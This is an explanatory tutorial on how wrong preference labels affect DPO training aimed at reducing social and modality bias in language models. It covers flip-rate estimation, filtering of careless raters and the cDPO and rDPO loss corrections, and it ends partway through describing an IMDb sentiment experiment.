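# Learning from noisy preference labels when training models to reduce bias

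## Preference pairs, wrong labels and three kinds of bias

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to write from a large body of text. Developers show the model two responses to the same prompt, label one as better, and adjust the model to make that response more likely, repeating this over thousands of prompts. This can make a model more helpful, and it can also make it less biased. To reduce bias, developers pair a fair answer with a stereotyped one, or an answer that fits a photograph with one that ignores it, and label the fair or fitting answer as better. Many preference labels are wrong. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of 20 to 40%, whether people or models did the labelling.

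A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred (chosen) and the other as rejected. The rater is whoever or whatever supplies the label. It may be a person, a reward model (a model trained to score responses as a rater would), an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses) or an automatic rule, such as "the response written without the picture is the worse one".

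The usual link between labels and quality is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score $r$, its reward, and sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The model also allows for some labels that favor the worse response, which happens about one time in eight when the better response leads by 2.

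### The margin and the DPO loss

The older way to train on such pairs takes two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, folded the two steps into one. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the best possible model under that penalty. Such a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

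$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the margin:

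$$m = \beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

In this formula $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The gain $g(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$ above its value in the reference model; it is negative if the response has become less likely. Putting $m$ into the Bradley-Terry formula gives $\sigma(m)$ as the probability of the label, and the DPO loss for the pair is

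$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

Minimizing the DPO loss makes the observed labels more probable. DPO needs no separate reward model, which is much of its appeal. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes it as a standard objective for training on fixed preference data.

A positive $m$ means that the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one since training began, though the model may still be more likely to write the rejected one. Every pair starts at $m = 0$ because the two models are identical before the first step. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses of 100 tokens (word pieces) each, the margin reaches 2 once training has made each token of the chosen response about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less.

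### Why the pairs a model contradicts pull hardest

Training moves the weights against the slope of the loss. Since $-\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

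The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write this weight as $1-p$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the label.

| Margin $m$ | Probability of the label, $\sigma(m)$ | Weight, $\sigma(-m)$ | Loss |
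|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.02 |

A pair at $m = -2$ therefore weighs more than seven times as much as a pair at $m = 2$, although the size of the step also depends on the bracket, which differs from pair to pair. On clean data this weighting makes sense, because the model has little left to learn from a pair with a large positive margin, while a negative margin indicates something it has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate, so simply dropping the weight is not a solution.

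Suppose a prompt asks for a reference letter for a woman applying for an engineering job, and the rater mistakenly marks the letter about her warmth as better than the letter about her skill. The model learns to write about skill from other pairs that are labelled correctly. As it does, the margin on the mislabelled pair falls below zero and the weight on that pair rises from 0.5 towards 1, while the weights on the correct pairs fall towards 0. Liang and colleagues warned in 2024 that this weighting can amplify wrong labels.

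For example, suppose a model trains on 100 similar pairs, ten of them flipped, and has reached a margin of 2 in the right direction on all of them. The 90 correct pairs have a total weight of 10.7 and the ten flipped ones a total of 8.8, so a tenth of the data accounts for 45% of the total weight. At a margin of about 2.2 the two totals cancel and learning stops, with the model giving the better response a probability of 0.9 when it should be close to 1. This agrees with a general result that Liang and colleagues proved. If the true probability of a preference is $P$ and the flip rate (the share of pairs whose label points the wrong way) is $\epsilon$, the best DPO solution gives $P + (1-2P)\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is below one half, the model still ranks the better response higher, but with less confidence.

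That is the mild case, since it assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike. A large network can also learn individual flipped pairs. According to *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), log losses of this type converge quickly but tend to overfit wrong labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the influence of a flipped pair under DPO levels off at a constant above zero, however strongly the model favors the response labeled as worse.

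The loss weights each pair by its margin alone, so a hard pair with a correct label can get the same weight as an easy pair with a wrong one. For example, if both have a margin of $m = -2$, both get a weight of 0.88.

### Bias in answers and bias in raters

Social bias is stereotyped or unequal treatment of groups of people in a model's answers. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which presents Spanish and Catalan bias tests, adopts a definition that covers both stereotyping and the unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, and traces them to historical and structural differences in power. In reference letters, for example, the bias shows only when one compares many letters, because each can look harmless alone. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts earlier work in which AI-written letters for men more often mentioned traits such as leadership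 and ability, and letters for women more often used words such as "communal".

Modality bias occurs when a vision-language model, which takes both an image and text as input, relies too much on one and neglects the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model is shown a photograph of a polar bear and asked whether the bear is white. It answers that the bear is brown, because most bears are. This is language bias, in which what the model has learned from text overrides the image. Vision bias is the reverse, and it can occur even when the answer is correct. In another of their examples, the model is asked whether a house is on the left, answers correctly, and then adds unrequested details about the image.

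Raters' own biases are a different kind because they are in the labels. Cho and colleagues mention preferences for length and confident wording, as well as the biases of LLM judges. A rater who prefers long answers will rank a long, stereotyped answer above a short, fair one even if they have no view on the stereotype, and training on that label then teaches the model the stereotype.

Statisticians use "bias" in another sense. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) call their loss an unbiased estimate because its average over random label flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. A model trained with a loss that is unbiased in this sense may still show social bias, for example by writing sexist letters.

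### What can be wrong with a label

The simplest assumption is that labels flip at random, with "chosen" and "rejected" equally likely to be swapped on every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues build on this assumption, as do many later methods. Random flips are the easiest errors to tolerate. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved that if there are enough pairs and the good and bad responses are easy to tell apart, the trained model's error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate approaches one half. Their proof assumes a simplified data distribution and a limited number of training steps.

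Systematic errors are label errors whose likelihood depends on the pair's content. Xu and colleagues argue that a single fixed error rate has no basis in practice, because long or difficult responses tire human raters, who then make more mistakes. They give each pair its own flip probability $\epsilon_x$, so that a label appears with probability $(1-\epsilon_x)p + \epsilon_x(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of that label without errors. Random flips are the special case in which $\epsilon_x$ is the same for every pair. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement between annotators, separates systematic from random variation because only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn. If that structure is a mistake, the model will learn the mistake more thoroughly from more data of the same type.

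Ties cause problems even when nobody makes a mistake. Two responses may be equally good or equally bad, but many labelling interfaces require a winner, so the label is close to a coin toss. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties. When each response is equally likely to be preferred, the ideal DPO margin is zero, but the loss keeps pushing the model towards whichever response was labelled the winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect in translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to DPO training lowered performance at nearly every distance from the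 reference model. Newer methods account for ties. Cho and colleagues treat a pair as clean, flipped or tied, and Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, let a pair's influence fall to zero.

People also disagree because they want different things, which is not an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear instructions as noise that better procedures can remove, and disagreement rooted in personal beliefs and experience as information worth keeping. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They attributed most disagreements to factors such as length, format or a vague prompt, and relatively few to errors. In one example that involves social bias, a user asks why Latinos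 are privileged. One response says that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and rejects the premise. Raters split over such pairs, and it is hard to say that either side mislabelled them.

Not every split between raters reflects settled views. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. They expect this most on value-laden questions. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so it may not average out. Raters can also be consistent and still disagree because they interpret a word differently, for example if one reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as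 "emotionally supportive".

Can the data show which of these is at work? With one forced choice from each anonymous rater, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that they cannot. A 50-50 split fits three quite different situations, which come apart only with richer questions:

| What lies behind the 50-50 split | Two different raters disagree | The same rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters abstain when allowed to |
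|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater answers at random | half the time | half the time | never |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | half the time | never | never |
| Everyone sees a tie but has to choose | half the time | half the time | always |

Asking the same rater twice reveals lasting disagreement between raters, and letting raters abstain reveals ties. These cases need different treatment, since one would want to clean up random answers but keep both sides of a real division. The result comes from a mathematical model checked in simulation, and it assumes that a rater's repeated answers are independent given the rater's type. Real raters may remember their first answer and so look more settled than they are.

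Debiasing data are especially prone to wrong labels because developers often make a model produce a response meant to be biased, then label it as rejected without reading it. In their work on vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues obtained language-biased responses by hiding the image. If the image shows a polar bear, a model that cannot see it guesses that the bear is brown, and the response is correctly rejected. If the bear is brown, the same guess is right but is still labelled as rejected. These errors are systematic because they occur mostly on ordinary subjects, where a guess from text alone is usually right. Data for reducing social bias can be mislabelled in the same way. A model told to write a stereotyped letter may write a decent one, which is still labelled as the worse of the two.

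## Estimating how many labels are wrong and what they cost

A developer can estimate how common such errors are by drawing a random sample of pairs, having a careful checker label them again, and counting how often the new label contradicts the old one. The checker shouldn't see the original label, because seeing it tends to sway people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), labellers who were shown a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to switch in 34%. The checker also needs the option of a tie, so that pairs with no better response don't count as errors.

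Suppose the sample has 200 pairs and the checker contradicts 50 of the labels. The disagreement rate $d$ is then 25%. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 200} = 0.031$, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of 19 to 31%. Four times as many pairs would halve the width of the interval. Ties can shrink the sample a lot. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. They agreed with an LLM judge on 41 of the other 57, or 72%, with an interval of 59 to 82%.

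Some of the disagreements are the checker's own mistakes. If the flip rate is $\epsilon$ and the checker errs on a share $\rho$ of pairs, the two labels differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = \epsilon(1-\rho) + (1-\epsilon)\rho, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \epsilon = \frac{d-\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

For a checker who errs 10% of the time, this gives $(0.25 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.20)$, or about 19%. The formula is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to scores from LLM judges. Their version gives the checker two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting right ones. The result depends heavily on how good the checker is, as the same 50 disagreements in 200 pairs show:

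| Checker's error rate | Estimated flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 19–31% |
| 5% | 22% | 16–29% |
| 10% | 19% | 11–26% |
| 20% | 8% | 0–18% |

These intervals leave out uncertainty about the checker's error rate. A developer has to estimate that rate, for example by mixing in pairs whose answer several experts have settled, and Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in their interval. If the 10% error rate came from 100 such pairs, the interval in the third row would widen to roughly 10–28%. Pairs that share a prompt or a rater also provide less information than pairs that don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by computing its intervals from resampled whole papers, each kept together with everything that belongs to it.

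A poor checker makes the correction unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. With a checker who is wrong 40% of the time, the denominator is 0.2, so every percentage point of sampling error becomes five. The estimate can even be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a correction based on only three known cases pushed three of four rates below zero. The checker's error rate in that work also ranged from 2% on a film catalogue to 22% on Amazon's, so no single value of $\rho$ would have suited both. An overall flip rate can likewise hide errors concentrated on one topic or group.

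The formula also assumes that the rater and the checker err independently, which is hard to guarantee. If both are wrong on a share $c$ of pairs, they disagree on a share $d = \epsilon + \rho - 2c$. With $d$ at 25% and $\rho$ at 10%, the flip rate $\epsilon$ could range from 15%, if the two are never wrong together, to 35%, if the checker errs only where the rater did. Hard pairs and shared assumptions mislead both, so an LLM judge is a weak check on labels from a similar model.

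### What the published rates measure

Most published figures are raw disagreement rates. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists several: 19 to 37% for people, 15 to just over 41% for LLM judges and 21 to 37% for reward models. The figures for people come from Zheng and colleagues, who found that two labellers disagreed 19% of the time when both picked a winner and 37% of the time when ties counted as well. Gao, Alon and Metzler present these as shares of wrong labels from crowd workers, though the 58 labellers were mostly graduate students and the figures measure disagreement. If two equally good raters each err independently on a share $e$ of pairs, they disagree on $2e(1-e)$ of them, so a disagreement rate of 19% implies an error rate of about 11%.

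In more recent studies, how often people agree varies widely with the question. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time. If all of that disagreement were error, each expert would be wrong on about 17% of pairs and a majority of three on about 8%. But agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life, which suggests that some of the disagreement was a matter of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time. The same arithmetic would make each of them wrong on a third of the pairs, but that makes little sense when no fact settles which argument is more persuasive. Taking the majority as the truth also has a drawback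 here. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how developers combine legitimate disagreements determines which interpretations a model can still learn.

Comparing scores from the same rater avoids the problem of differing tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases in one dataset, and in 36% in another, where the standard of similarity was looser. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These figures measure inconsistency, so they miss mistakes that a rater makes consistently. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters also scored content as about 13 points less harmful on average.

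LLM judges are usually checked against the majority vote of human raters. The LLM-based labels in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) matched the majority of three people on 81% of 400 pairs, and LLM judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) agreed with one another on 78% of comparisons. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) re-examined text-labelling tasks from 14 papers and found that LLMs agreed with the human coders more than crowd workers did, scoring 0.33 versus 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, because if people and judges both favor long answers, they will agree on pairs that both get wrong.

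Other estimates come from models alone. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. A rate near one half may reflect the classifier's errors as much as the labels', since a classifier that can't learn raters' preferences will disagree with their labels about half the time. *RLTHF* (2025) offers a way to test such flags. Its reward model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and DPO worked better after the researchers reversed all of those labels. They conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. If so, at least an eighth of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, though the better training results are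 only indirect evidence.

### Exposing careless raters

An audit measures a dataset's flip rate but doesn't show who caused the errors. To find out, companies that hire raters can plant questions with known answers or repeat some pairs, and for LLM judges they can swap the order of the responses. When Zheng and colleagues did this swap in 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of very similar answers. These checks don't work for ordinary chatbot users, who write their own prompts and see each pair once.

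Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a design for that case: one of the two responses comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Let $\mu$ be the share of prompts on which an attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and $\eta$ a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always reads. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

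$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

With $\mu = 0.98$ and 50 labels each, an attentive user with $\eta = 0.98$ should pick the stronger model about 49 times, and a careless user with $\eta = 0.2$ about 30 times. Because a random click is wrong half the time, the attentive user mislabels 1% of pairs and the careless user 40%. The method doesn't use the text, but it needs a separate estimate of $\mu$, since a careful user comparing two similar models ($\mu = 0.6$, $\eta = 1$) picks the stronger one as often as a careless user comparing two very different models ($\mu = 1$, $\eta = 0.2$). Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate $\mu$.

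The design was tested on 400 simulated users, who followed a reward model's scores when attentive and chose at random otherwise. Dropping the 20% of users who seemed least attentive raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model over the untrained one by 1 to 6 points in four settings. When both responses came from the same model, the filter had no difference in model strength to judge users by, and the win rate stayed at 59%. Real users may also have reasons to prefer the weaker model. If the stronger model writes more stereotyped answers, a user who keeps rejecting them will look careless, and the filter would drop the labels a debiasing project most needs.

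### How much wrong labels cost

Gao and colleagues measured the cost by adding the errors themselves. Real data don't come with true labels, so they trained T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. The model they wanted to improve was the much smaller T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. For each prompt they sampled eight responses, grouped them into four pairs and labelled the pairs in one of three ways:

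- **Random flips:** errors are equally likely on every pair.
- **Stochastic errors:** labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between the true scores divided by a constant $\gamma$. A higher $\gamma$ means more errors.
- **Gaussian errors:** each score gets a random error from a bell curve before the comparison, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

They adjusted each source to produce flip rates from 5 to 50%, trained with DPO, and measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model got a better T5-XXL score than the model before training. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The three sources had similar effects at the same flip rate. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong, keeping the win rate above 50%, but training on purely random labels made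 the model worse.

Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularization, meaning tighter limits on what the model can learn, did not help. A larger $\beta$ brought no general gain and sometimes hurt performance. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly hurt it.

Filtering helped against some kinds of error but not others. The filter removed pairs whose two scores were close, keeping those in which the better response would win with a probability above some threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs but still improved results at all flip rates for stochastic and Gaussian errors, which fall mostly on close pairs. Random flips are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so the filter left their flip rate unchanged and did not improve results. At a threshold of 0.99,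 too little data remained and performance fell. The filter also relied on the T5-XXL scores, which the experiment defined as the truth. Developers have only imperfect substitutes for such scores, and *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) has since compared 13 cleaning methods that rely on them.

The simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in real labels. T5-XXL was trained on human labels that contain errors, and because it both set the correct labels and scored the results, any preference it learned, such as for long answers, would count as quality. It also gives only one correct label per pair, which leaves no room for legitimate disagreement. And none of the three error sources consistently favors one kind of content, as a rater with a stereotype would. The finding that the type of error hardly matters therefore applies only to these three types.

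Later experiments on newer models partly agree. Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, while Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the pair, such as length. The table gives win rates in percent for plain DPO. Luo and colleagues compared each model with one trained on clean labels, and Xu and colleagues compared each with the model before DPO, so only the changes within a column are comparable.

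| Flip rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B (Luo) | Llama-3.1-8B (Xu) | Mistral-7B (Xu) | Pythia-1B on HH_Golden (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 87.0 |
| 10% | 45.9 | – | – | 34.1 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 62.9 | 45.8 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 34.5 | – | – | 21.1 |
| 40% | – | 56.1 | 35.4 | 26.9 |

The Qwen model lost four points for each of the first two steps and seven for the third, much like T5-Large. The two largest models lost only three to five points per step between flip rates of 20% and 40%. Pythia-1B on the HH_Golden dataset is the exception, losing 53 points at a flip rate of just 10%. Xu and colleagues link this fragility to HH_Golden's chosen and rejected responses coming from visibly different sources, which makes it easier for the model to overfit wrong labels. Many debiasing pairs share this feature, for example when one response comes from a model that saw the image and the other from a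 model that did not. For such data, a flip rate of 10% may hurt performance far more than the T5 results suggest.

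## Correcting the loss when the error rate is known

A developer who has estimated the flip rate can build it into the loss. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) for this in a 2023 note, and Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Both methods assume that labels are flipped at random at a known rate $\epsilon$ below one half, and combine the loss on the given label with the loss on the reversed label. cDPO adds the reversed-label loss while rDPO subtracts it, so they push the margin in opposite directions.

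Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of the margin, so the loss on the reversed label is $\ell(-m)$. Because $\log(1+e^{m}) = m + \log(1+e^{-m})$, the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

$$\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m.$$

cDPO takes a weighted average of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \epsilon m.$$

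The cDPO loss is label smoothing, an older technique for classifiers that lowers the target from 1 to slightly less, here $1-\epsilon$. Its extra term $\epsilon m$ penalizes large margins. Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same loss from the probability of the observed label, which under random flips is $(1-\epsilon)\sigma(m) + \epsilon\sigma(-m)$. The loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability. With enough data, minimizing the negative logarithm itself gives the same margin as clean labels would, while minimizing the bound gives a smaller one.

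rDPO starts from a requirement: averaged over random flips, the loss should equal the loss on clean labels. Suppose the corrected loss is $a$ times the loss on the label plus $b$ times the loss on its reverse, and let $m$ be the margin in the correct direction. A correct label then costs $a\,\ell(m) + b\,\ell(-m)$, with probability $1-\epsilon$, and a flipped one costs $a\,\ell(-m) + b\,\ell(m)$, with probability $\epsilon$. For the average to be $\ell(m)$, the coefficients of $\ell(m)$ must add up to 1 and those of $\ell(-m)$ to 0:

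$$(1-\epsilon)a + \epsilon b = 1, \qquad \epsilon a + (1-\epsilon) b = 0.$$

The solution is $a = (1-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$ and $b = -\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$. Written for a pair whose margin on the given label is $m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\, m.$$

So rDPO rewards large margins, while cDPO penalizes them. As a check, the table gives the averages for a flip rate of 20% and a model with a margin of 1 in the correct direction. The clean loss in this case is 0.313.

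| Loss | On a correct label | On a flipped label | Average (80% correct, 20% flipped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

The rDPO average matches the clean loss. The cDPO average is further from the clean loss than the plain DPO average is, because smoothing acts like a second round of flips. On average, cDPO at a flip rate of $\epsilon$ behaves like plain DPO at a flip rate of $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, which here is 32%.

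rDPO pays for its correct average with a wider spread. Its losses on the two labels are 1.67 apart, compared with 1 for DPO and 0.6 for cDPO. In general the gap is $m/(1-2\epsilon)$, so at a flip rate of 40% a single flip changes the rDPO loss by five times the margin. The average comes out right over many pairs, but any small batch can be far off.

### How hard each pair pulls

The linear terms in the two losses shift the DPO weight, $\sigma(-m)$, by a constant:

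$$w_{\text{cDPO}} = \sigma(-m) - \epsilon, \qquad w_{\text{rDPO}} = \sigma(-m) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, cDPO subtracts 0.20 from every weight and rDPO adds 0.33:

| Margin $m$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

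The cDPO weight reaches zero at a margin of $m = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, or 1.39 when $\epsilon = 0.2$, and is negative beyond it, so training reduces larger margins. A model that has memorized a flipped pair therefore eventually gives the wrong label a probability of 80% instead of nearly 100%.

The rDPO weight never reaches zero, and rDPO makes flipped pairs pull harder as well as correct ones. It works because correct pairs outnumber flipped ones. In the earlier example, ten of 100 similar pairs are flipped. At a margin of 2 in the right direction, the correct pairs outweigh the flipped ones by only 1.9 under plain DPO, while 100 clean pairs would pull with a total weight of 11.9. Under rDPO with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the correct pairs have a total weight of 22.0 and the flipped ones 10.1, which leaves the same 11.9. Under cDPO, the two totals are 1.7 and 7.8, so the margin shrinks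 and settles at about 1.5, below the 2.2 of plain DPO.

This cancelling works only while the model treats correct and flipped pairs alike. A large network can memorize individual pairs, and then other pairs no longer limit each one's margin. Under plain DPO, the weight of a memorized pair approaches zero, so its margin grows ever more slowly. Under rDPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the weight stays above 0.33, so the margin keeps growing at a steady rate and the loss falls without limit. This also happens to flipped pairs, whose margins grow in favour of the wrong response.

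According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a popular training tool, DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected response less likely, and less often by making the chosen one more likely. If the margin keeps growing, the probability of the rejected response then moves toward zero, even if it is a good response that a rater rejected by mistake. DPO has no separate penalty for drifting from the reference model, and relies on weights that shrink as the margin grows to slow the drift. rDPO's weights shrink less. At a flip rate of 40%, they all lie between 2 and 3, so rDPO comes close to the unweighted version of DPO with which Rafailov and colleagues saw models degenerate.

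A developer can limit the problem by training for only a pass or two over the data, or by stopping once accuracy on held-out pairs falls. The developer can also correct a different loss. The algebra behind rDPO works for any loss that one can compute for both orders of a pair, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that it covers IPO, a relative of DPO that uses the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. Corrected in the same way, IPO has a finite target of $1/(2(1-2\epsilon))$ (0.83 at a flip rate of 20%), so even a model that memorizes every pair stops at that margin.

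### How much more data the noise requires

Chowdhury and colleagues also proved a guarantee for rDPO. With high probability, the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of trainable weights and $n$ the number of pairs. The shortfall in reward follows the same pattern. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the bound for plain DPO on clean labels, so noise multiplies the error by $1/(1-2\epsilon)$. To bring the error back down, a developer needs more pairs by the square of that factor.

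| Flip rate | Error multiplied by | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times |

The square comes from the noise itself, not from the method of proof. If 60% of careful raters would prefer response A, randomly flipping labels at a rate of 40% shrinks that majority to 52%. Its lead over an even split falls from 10 percentage points to 2, and detecting a lead one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many labels. For close pairs, no loss function can avoid the need for these extra labels.

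The proof relies on strict assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, flips must be random, and the developer must know $\epsilon$. The model must also be log-linear, so that the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. For a language model, this means training only the last layer. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove. The proof also assumes limits on the size of the weights and outputs, which rules out runaway margins.

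Coverage is the most important assumption for debiasing. The pairs come from the starting model, so its responses must vary in every feature that the better model would use. If the model's letters almost never mention a woman's engineering skill, the pairs offer little evidence on whether raters prefer letters that do, even if every label is correct.

The guarantee also does not prove that plain DPO fails. Liang and colleagues, as well as Im and Li, show that plain DPO can still rank responses correctly. Random flips reduce the model's confidence, which rDPO can restore.

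### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiment used film reviews from IMDb. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, to complete a review positively given its first 20 tokens. For each opening, they sampled four completions, which make six pairs, and labelled the pairs with a sentiment classifier whose labels they treated as correct. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, kept 10,000 for training, and flipped each label with a probability of 40%.

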